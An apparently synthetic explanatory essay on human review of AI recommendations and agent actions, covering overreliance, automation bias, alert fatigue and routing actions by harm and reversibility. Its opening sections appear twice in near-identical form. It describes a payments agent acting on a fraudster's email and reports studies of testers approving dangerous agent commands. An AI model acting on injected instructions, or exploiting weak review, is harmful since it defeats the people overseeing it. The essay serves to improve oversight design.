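# Designing human review of AI recommendations: friction, recording one's own judgment first, and batch review

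## Why people approve wrong AI recommendations

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system makes a *recommendation* and a person, the *reviewer*, accepts, changes or rejects it. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a plan, or an action that the system will carry out once somebody agrees. For example, dermatologists consult a classifier's classification of a skin lesion, and programmers approve a coding assistant's commands. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Review improves safety only if reviewers notice when the recommendation is wrong, and in many experiments a large share of reviewers don't.

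In an invented example, a company with a few hundred suppliers uses an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools that can change things in the world) to read invoices, match them to purchase orders and propose payments. An accounts clerk approves the payments. On Tuesday, a fraudster emails "our new bank details" in the name of a packaging firm that the company has paid every month for six years, and the agent updates the supplier record. On Thursday, the agent proposes paying the firm €48,200. The screen shows the firm's name, the amount, the account number and a green tick for the matching order. The clerk presses Approve after four seconds, as she did for the previous thirty-one payments, all of which were correct.

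The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective when it improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or raising the quality of decisions. The clerk contributed only her name in the approval log, even though she knew that suppliers seldom change banks, had the firm's phone number, and could have called in three minutes.

### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

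*Overreliance* is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, lay the possibilities out as a grid. With the two rates that researchers compute from it, the grid looks like this:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance (its share of this row is the *hit rate*) | Underreliance |
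| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance (its share of this row is the *false-alarm rate*) | Correct rejection |

The grid assumes that every recommendation is clearly right or clearly wrong. This is true of a recommendation about a payment, but a generated report can be partly right. Passi and colleagues warn that the usual measures are poorly suited to such cases.

The names of the rates come from signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI. "False alarm" is a confusing label here because the "signal" is a correct recommendation. A false alarm means that the reviewer approves a wrong recommendation and the fraudulent payment goes out, not that the reviewer objects to a correct one.

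Two further numbers summarise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Discrimination* (d′) is how well the reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It is zero for a reviewer who accepts both at the same rate, and it grows as the hit rate rises further above the false-alarm rate. *Response bias* (c) is the reviewer's general tendency to accept or reject recommendations, regardless of their quality. It is negative for a reviewer who tends to accept and positive for one who tends to reject.

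Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated both numbers for ten datasets of human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. People were not good enough at telling good advice from bad, and they also took too little advice. When a person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the person switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the person kept their answer in 80%. So overreliance isn't the only problem. People who already have an answer tend to keep it, right or wrong, but the clerk had none when the proposal came up on her screen.

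A reviewer who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 100%, and a d′ of zero. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right 77% of the time, so this reviewer would score 77% without reading anything. The problem gets worse with a better system. Suppose the company's agent gets 980 of 1,000 payments right. Approving all of them yields 98% correct decisions. A careful colleague stops ten of the twenty wrong payments but also holds up 5% of the right ones, which is 49 payments, so she scores 94.1%. By accuracy she is the worse reviewer, although she kept ten wrong payments from leaving the bank and caused only some phone calls and a few late transfers.

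*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research evaluations for mostly reporting accuracy and agreement with the AI, neither of which shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

### Four explanations of a four-second approval

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several mechanisms that hinder people overseeing AI agents. Four of them could each explain the clerk's click. It helps to distinguish them because a fix for one may do nothing for another.

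In *automation bias*, a reviewer defers to a machine, accepting its suggestion and disregarding information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, and omission, where a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. The clerk made an error of commission. She would have made an error of omission if the agent had overlooked a duplicate invoice and she had let it pass because no warning appeared.

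*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing a category they believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters made up the AI, so these figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. A deployed product with fewer errors might do less damage, or more damage per error if readers trusted it more. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of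 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

Knowing about the danger may not help much. The trial behind *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave some doctors error-free suggestions from a language model and others suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases. All of them had had training in AI, and nobody had to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the clean advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice. (The newsletter also speaks of a 14-point drop, which the two means don't yield, so the figures deserve some caution.)

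*Anchoring* is the pull of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. A colleague's pencilled note could have this effect as well as an AI recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before they have formed their own. The clerk asked herself only whether the account on the screen looked all right, and it was much easier to say yes to that than to work out where the €48,200 should go.

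*Complacency* is checking less because the system is usually right, and it is partly reasonable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. With AI agents, repeated permission prompts cause a closely related problem, approval fatigue.

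*Loss of situation awareness* can affect even an alert reviewer. Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is going on around the task. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring the automation and must suddenly act lacks that feel and works from minimal information. The clerk is in that position all day. The agent had read the email, treated it as genuine and changed the supplier record on Tuesday. By Thursday the fraudster's account was the account on file, and nothing on the approval screen linked it to an email.

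Experiments rarely isolate one of these causes. In the mammogram study, the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged complacency, and the category on the screen could have both anchored participants' judgments and led them to defer to it, so none of the study's figures measures automation bias alone. The distinction still matters for design. Hiding the agent's proposal until the clerk has written down her own answer counters anchoring, but if she doesn't know that the record changed on Tuesday, she may well write down the fraudster's account number herself.

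Psychologists often explain this with *dual-process theory*, associated with Tversky and Kahneman, which separates fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). People make routine decisions using System 1, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that they do not easily switch to System 2 in the middle of a task. On this view, the clerk approved payment number 32 using System 1, as she had the 31 before it, and something outside her has to prompt her to switch.

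In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat blind acceptance as a choice. People weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking a recommendation against what they stand to gain, and accept it without checking when the effort isn't worth it. This account is compatible with the view that people need a jolt to make them think, since a jolt can change what they lose by not thinking. But it predicts more precisely when explanations, a popular remedy, should work.

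### Why explanations have not been enough

Having the AI explain its recommendations has a poor record of curbing overreliance, although the explanations are meant to help the clerk spot bad reasoning. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to curb overreliance into designs that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and designs that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Explanations belong to the second group.

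In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). That looks more like a greater tendency to accept advice than a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues compared sixteen conditions with explanations and found no clear overall improvement in that ability either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who used the explanations more said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. This correlation doesn't show whether explanations build trust or trusting people are more likely to read them.

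Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations help when checking the explanation is much easier than solving the task. They argued that earlier experiments had used tasks where the two took about the same effort. For example, reading an AI's account of a passage takes about as long as reading the passage. So they built a task in which they could vary the effort each required. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time (people working alone in pilots were right 83.5% of the time). The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

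In a study with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to search by hand. The researchers then wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right, up"). Participants had to trace these directions step by step to check them, and they overrelied as much as those who got no explanation. In an exploratory study, 15 people saw a version in which the path turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and they accepted the wrong answer 0% of the time on average. In a study with 114 participants, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze produced less overreliance than a bonus of one cent.

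These results are four years old and come from experiments with mazes. The design also made explanations look more useful than they might otherwise be, because whenever the simulated AI erred, its explanation accurately showed the error. Explanations from real systems may not. Passi and colleagues describe studies in which people were convinced by explanations that contained contradictions and fabrications. In one experiment they cite, giving people background facts cut their agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. But background facts also raised people's confidence in their own judgment, even when the facts were false.

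Reassuringly, people in the maze work never went along with the AI when they could see that it was wrong. I would not extend that finding far beyond mazes, and *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution.

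## Why people approve wrong AI recommendations

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system makes a *recommendation* and a person, the *reviewer*, accepts, changes or rejects it. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a plan, or an action that the system will carry out once the reviewer approves it. Reviewers include dermatologists who consult a classifier's output on a skin lesion and programmers who approve a coding assistant's commands. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Review improves safety only if people notice wrong recommendations, and in many experiments a large share of reviewers don't.

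Suppose a company with a few hundred suppliers uses an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, with tools that can change things in the world) to read invoices, match them to purchase orders and propose payments, which a clerk approves. The agent proposes paying €48,200 to a packaging firm that the company has paid every month for six years. The screen shows the firm's name, the amount, an account number and a green tick for the matching order. The account number is new because two days earlier a fraudster emailed "our new bank details" in the firm's name, and the agent updated the supplier record. The clerk presses Approve after four seconds, as she did for the previous 31 payments, which were all correct.

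The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective when it improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or raising the quality of decisions. The clerk could have improved the outcome because she knew that suppliers seldom change banks and could have checked with the supplier in a three-minute phone call. She approved the recommendation without calling, so her review added only her name to the approval log.

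### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

*Overreliance* is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, lay the possibilities out as a grid. With the two rates that researchers compute from it, the grid looks like this:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
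|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance (its share of this row is the *hit rate*) | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance (its share of this row is the *false-alarm rate*) | Correct rejection |

The grid works when a recommendation is either clearly right or clearly wrong, as with a payment. But a generated report can be partly right, and Passi and colleagues warn that the usual measures work poorly in such cases.

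The names of the rates come from signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The term "false alarm" is confusing here because the "signal" is a right recommendation. A false alarm therefore means that the reviewer approved a wrong recommendation and the fraudulent payment went out, not that the reviewer questioned a legitimate payment.

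Two further numbers summarise the hit and false-alarm rates. *Discrimination*, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It is zero when the reviewer accepts both at the same rate, and it grows as the hit rate rises further above the false-alarm rate. *Response bias*, written c, measures the reviewer's general tendency to accept (negative c) or reject (positive c) recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

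*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated both numbers for ten datasets of human decisions, on subjects that included skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. People were too poor at telling good advice from bad, and they also took too little advice. When a person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the person kept the correct answer in 80%. Overreliance is therefore only part of the problem. People who already have an answer tend to keep it, right or wrong, but the clerk had none when the proposal came up on her screen.

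A reviewer who accepts every recommendation has a hit rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 100%, and a d′ of zero. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right 77% of the time, so this reviewer would score 77% without reading anything. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the AI improves. If the company's agent gets 980 of 1,000 payments right, approving all of them yields 98% correct decisions. A careful colleague who stops ten of the twenty wrong payments but also holds up 49 (5%) of the right ones scores 94.1%. By accuracy she is the worse reviewer, although she kept ten wrong payments from leaving the bank and her mistakes led to some phone calls and a few late transfers.

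*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers' evaluations for mostly reporting accuracy and agreement with the AI. Neither measure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

### Four explanations of a four-second approval

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several mechanisms that hinder people overseeing AI agents. Any one of four could explain the clerk's click. It helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one may not work for another.

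A reviewer shows *automation bias* when they defer to a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, and omission, where a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. The clerk's approval was an error of commission. If the agent had overlooked a duplicate invoice and the clerk had let it pass because no warning appeared, that would have been an error of omission.

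*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing a category that they believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and twelve of the other forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had made up the AI, so these figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and they may not carry over to a real product in a clinic. The direction of the effect is harder to dispute, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong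 AI advice also pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

Knowing about the danger may not help much. The trial behind *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave some doctors error-free suggestions from a language model and others suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All of them had had training in AI, and nobody had to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the clean advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice. (The newsletter also speaks of a 14-point drop, which the two means don't yield, so its figures deserve some caution.)

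*Anchoring* is the tendency of the first answer a person sees to pull their later judgment towards it. A colleague's note could have this effect as well as an AI recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own. The clerk asked herself whether the account on the screen looked all right, which was much easier to say yes to than if she had first worked out where the €48,200 ought to go.

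*Complacency* is checking less because the system is usually right, which is partly reasonable. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. With AI agents, repeated permission prompts cause a similar problem called approval fatigue.

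*Loss of situation awareness* can affect even an alert reviewer. Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening around the task. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring the automation lacks that feel and, when suddenly required to act, works from minimal information. The clerk is in that position all day. On Tuesday, the agent had read the email, treated it as genuine and changed the supplier record. By Thursday, the fraudster's account was the account on file, and the approval screen didn't show that it had come from an email.

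Experiments rarely isolate one of these causes. In the mammogram study, the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged complacency, and the category on the screen could have anchored participants' judgments as well as led them to defer, so none of the study's figures measures automation bias alone. The distinction still matters for design. Hiding the agent's proposal until the clerk has written down her own answer counters anchoring, but a clerk who doesn't know that the record changed on Tuesday may well write down the fraudster's account number.

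Psychologists often explain all this with *dual-process theory*, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman and separates fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). People make routine decisions mostly with System 1, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that they do not easily switch in the middle of a task. On this view, the clerk approved payment number 32 as automatically as the 31 before it, and something external has to interrupt her to make her think deliberately.

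In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) instead treat blind acceptance as a choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, perhaps without noticing, and accept the recommendation blindly when checking isn't worth it. The two accounts are compatible, since a jolt can make it less attractive not to think, but this one gives a sharper prediction about when one popular remedy should work.

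### Why explanations have not been enough

Having the AI explain its recommendations has a poor record of reducing overreliance. The hope is that reviewers who can read the AI's reasons will spot the bad ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to curb overreliance into designs that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and designs that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Explanations are the main tool for improving that understanding.

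In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in plain language raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). This looks more like a greater tendency to accept advice (response bias) than a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong (discrimination). Berger and colleagues examined sixteen conditions with explanations and found no clear overall rise in discrimination either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This correlation could mean that explanations build trust, or that trusting people are more likely to read them.

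Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations help when checking the explanation is much easier than solving the task. They argued that earlier experiments had used tasks where both took about the same effort, such as answering questions about a passage with a written rationale to read alongside it. So they built a task in which they could vary the effort each required. Participants had to identify the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time (people alone had been right 83.5% of the time in pilots). The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

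With 340 participants, highlighting the AI's suggested path made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which are very tedious to search by hand. Participants who got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") had to trace it step by step to check it, and they overrelied about as much as those who got no explanation. In an exploratory study, 15 people saw a version in which the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and they accepted the wrong answer 0% of the time on average. With 114 participants, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent.

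These results are four years old and come from maze tasks. The design also favored explanations, because whenever the simulated AI made an error, its explanation showed the error faithfully, which real systems do not guarantee. Passi and colleagues describe research in which people found explanations convincing even though these contained contradictions and fabrications. In another experiment they cite, people with access to background facts agreed with 47% of wrong answers, compared with 61% for people without access. But background facts also made people more confident in their own judgment when the facts were false.

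The zero in the blue-path study suggests that people don't follow AI recommendations they can see are wrong, but this may hold only when the error is as obvious as a path through a wall. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026), 150 people worked with a chatbot that slipped manipulative recommendations into ordinary help. Participants who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more of the manipulation but followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else.

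The maze result applies fairly directly to the payments company. The explanation "Invoice matches order; supplier confirmed updated bank details by email" is false because the email came from the fraudster. Checking it takes as long as investigating the payment from scratch, and until someone does, it reassures the reviewer. A line showing the old and new account numbers side by side, with the date of the change, takes two seconds to check.

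### Where the other remedies come from

Doctors had been trying to interrupt their own intuitions for reasons unrelated to AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a *cognitive forcing strategy* as paying attention to how one is making a decision and deliberately choosing analytic reasoning where intuition tends to go wrong. Training people to do this has had mixed results in trials. Mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children, but medical students trained in forcing strategies made no fewer errors on computer-based cases.

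A clinician has to remember to use a strategy of this sort at the right moment. Designers of AI tools, notably Buçinca and colleagues (2021), built such strategies into the software as *cognitive forcing functions*, which are delays or required questions at the moment of decision that make the reviewer reason about the case. They are one kind of *friction*, meaning any step that a designer deliberately adds to a review and that requires time or effort from the reviewer.

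Most of the other explanations come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, including monitoring the automation. The operator must still handle the hard cases, but loses the skills to take over because the easy cases that provided practice are now automated. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and she calls the monitor's task "impossible".

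She proposed automatic alarms for rare events, a period of hands-on control in each shift, and simulator practice where hands-on control isn't possible. She warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because this would teach them to distrust the system. Planting errors in a review queue raises the same concern. She also warned that having people check a computer's decisions can make performance worse. In one study she cites, performance was worse with computer aid because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's.

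### An inventory for overseers of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this older work to AI agents in a position paper based on existing research, with no new experiment. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": reliable oversight takes attention, critical judgment, skill in the task and awareness of what the agent is doing, and long use of automation wears down each of these. They say agents also produce more material, faster, than anyone can follow, while the same person must both use the system and police it. They warn that developers may then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, which would favour confident, skimmable output that people would approve even faster.

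The evidence is stronger for some links in that chain than for others. Solid experiments support overreliance in the moment. The evidence for long-term decline is thinner and includes self-reports, among them a blog post and an anonymous Reddit thread. The brain-activity study cited in the paper looked at people writing essays with a language model, which is quite different from approving an agent's actions. The paper itself calls the training loop "potential".

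One proposed answer is "cognitive scaffolding", support that developers build into the agent and employers build into the job. This support falls into six categories. The payments column below is an illustration.

| Category | Mechanisms in the inventory | For supplier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; choosing whether to see the AI's output; questions at high-stakes moments; verification before a consequential step | The clerk enters the expected account before the agent's appears |
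| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; batch review; automated pre-checks; supportive interfaces | Software compares account numbers; the clerk sees only the mismatches |
| Behavioral monitoring | Tracking review time, overrides and requests for evidence; planted errors; audits | A fake change of bank details turns up now and then |
| Trainings and exercises | Doing the task without AI; learning which errors to expect; noticing one's own flagging attention | One morning a month, clerks match invoices by hand |
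| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Nobody approves payments for a whole afternoon |
| Role design | Competent reviewers; no personal stake in approval; incentives that reward scrutiny | No target for payments cleared per hour |

Role design follows Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The reviewer has to want to do the job well, be able to, and work somewhere that rewards it. Mitchell and colleagues use the six categories to organise the literature, "not as a definitive taxonomy", and a mechanism's inclusion in the table is not evidence that it works. A few entries, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence as stakes rise, are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues concede that behavioral monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data against staff. They also observe that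 probing questions can fail together because they depend on the reviewer's attention at that moment, while breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits keep working when the reviewer has stopped thinking.

The paper considers the objection that the harm is modest and temporary, because people learned how far to trust search engines and will do the same with AI agents. It responds, correctly, that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise when the plan is already under way. The paper also claims that capabilities are advancing too fast for people to adapt. This is harder to assess, because nobody has followed the same overseers for years.

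Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the argument that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person reads a good log badly and that no interface fixes a shift that is too long. The maze experiments support the case for better tools a little more than this suggests, because people did check when checking took little effort. However, the paper on those experiments also notes early evidence that users may dislike the systems that reduce their overreliance, so a company that chooses tools by staff satisfaction could well choose the wrong ones.

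The broadest objection to human review is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make it unnecessary. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight today. It adds that training on human preferences is only as good as the people who state them. For example, if the company gives the agent its approval log as a record of good work, the €48,200 payment will be counted as a success.

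## Deciding which recommendations a person should review

The simplest policy is to ask a person about every action. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, did this by default for most subscribers, asking permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic then switched them to a mode in which software checks each action and people see far fewer prompts. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes figures on how people had answered the old prompts.

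### Why asking about everything fails

Users approve 97% of permission prompts. (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March, gave 93%.) Anthropic attributes this largely to *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests repeat. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If 98% of the payments agent's proposals are right, a perfect clerk approves 98% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of its prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. To tell whether reviewers are careless, we need the share of wrong requests they approve, which we can't calculate from an approval log because nobody has marked which requests were wrong.

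Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the rest approved it. The software check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

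These figures come from a vendor and support its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over a session. Even at the start, before fatigue had much time to set in, testers approved 83% of dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts can't fully solve the problem.

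But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need changing more often, or people may read them more carefully, and the figure can't separate the two explanations.

Constant prompts also lead people to switch review off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had set the agent to run without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts a session. So the realistic alternative to showing fewer prompts is often no review at all.

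Hospitals met the same problem earlier, with software that interrupts a clinician to warn of a drug interaction or recommend a vaccine. The clinician can accept the alert or override it, and overriding corresponds to the clerk's Approve. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The study aimed to distinguish between two explanations of *alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much to sift through and too many of the alerts are uninformative. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

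The data fitted overload better. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Workload, measured in patients or visits, made no detectable difference. New reminders did not generally lose their effect over the months, but only six had enough data for a test. A randomized trial that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The study was observational, and clinicians with complicated patients may have had good reasons to dismiss more reminders. Still, it suggests removing uninformative requests, such as asking a clerk to approve the same rent to the same account for the twelfth time, before worrying about how busy the reviewer is.

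Overrides, like approvals, can be correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and experts judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert but still act on it, by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart tracing, even though the log records the alert only as ignored.

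### Sorting the actions

Alternatively, the designer can decide in advance which actions a person should review. The designer starts by listing every type of action the agent can take, including those that don't look like decisions. The payments agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, edits supplier records, emails suppliers and proposes payments. The company had a clerk review the payments but not the edits to supplier records, and the fraud was carried out through those edits.

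Next, the designer rates each type by how much harm a wrong action could do. Anthropic graded coding sessions on a scale that could serve as a model. It runs from 0, for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all of a firm's source code. Deleting rows from a live database rates a 7.

That scale mixes harm with reversibility, which deserves its own rating because it determines when the check has to happen. A check afterwards may be enough if somebody can undo the error, but a reviewer has to catch a permanent error before the action runs. Reversibility depends on the setting as well as the action. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can be undone in a version-controlled repository but not in storage that keeps no old versions. Similarly, a regular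 supplier will usually refund an overpayment, but a fraudster won't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission prompts make clear whether the user can reverse the action.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Designers should also rate whether a person could detect an error from what the screen shows. In 31 of the file-damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. When the error isn't visible, more time looking at the same screen doesn't help, so the designer has to change the display or require a check that doesn't depend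 on it, such as a phone call.

The three ratings together determine the route. For the payments company, the result might look like this:

| Rating | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Automatic checks only | Reading an invoice and matching it to an order |
| Modest harm, many similar cases, errors that show up in comparison | Batch review | Routine payments to long-standing accounts |
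| Moderate harm, error visible on one screen | Single review | A payment that differs from its order |
| Serious harm, hard to undo, or an error that the screen can't show | Strict verification | A change of bank details, or the first payment after one |

In batch review, the reviewer judges related actions together. In strict verification, the reviewer confirms the facts using a source outside the agent before the action runs.

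Some actions should be forbidden outright, with no option for a reviewer to approve them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes an approval gate that first applies rules forbidding actions, then rules allowing them, and sends whatever remains to a person. The checker in Claude Code's new mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command personally. The payments company might forbid its agent to approve its own proposals.

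Designers also decide which actions an agent may take without asking. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets coding agents read logs and edit files in the user's project and data folders without a prompt. The agents must always ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because an agent could change its own permissions by editing its configuration. Claude Code also allows edits inside the project without a prompt, which Anthropic justifies by noting that developers can review them later with version control.

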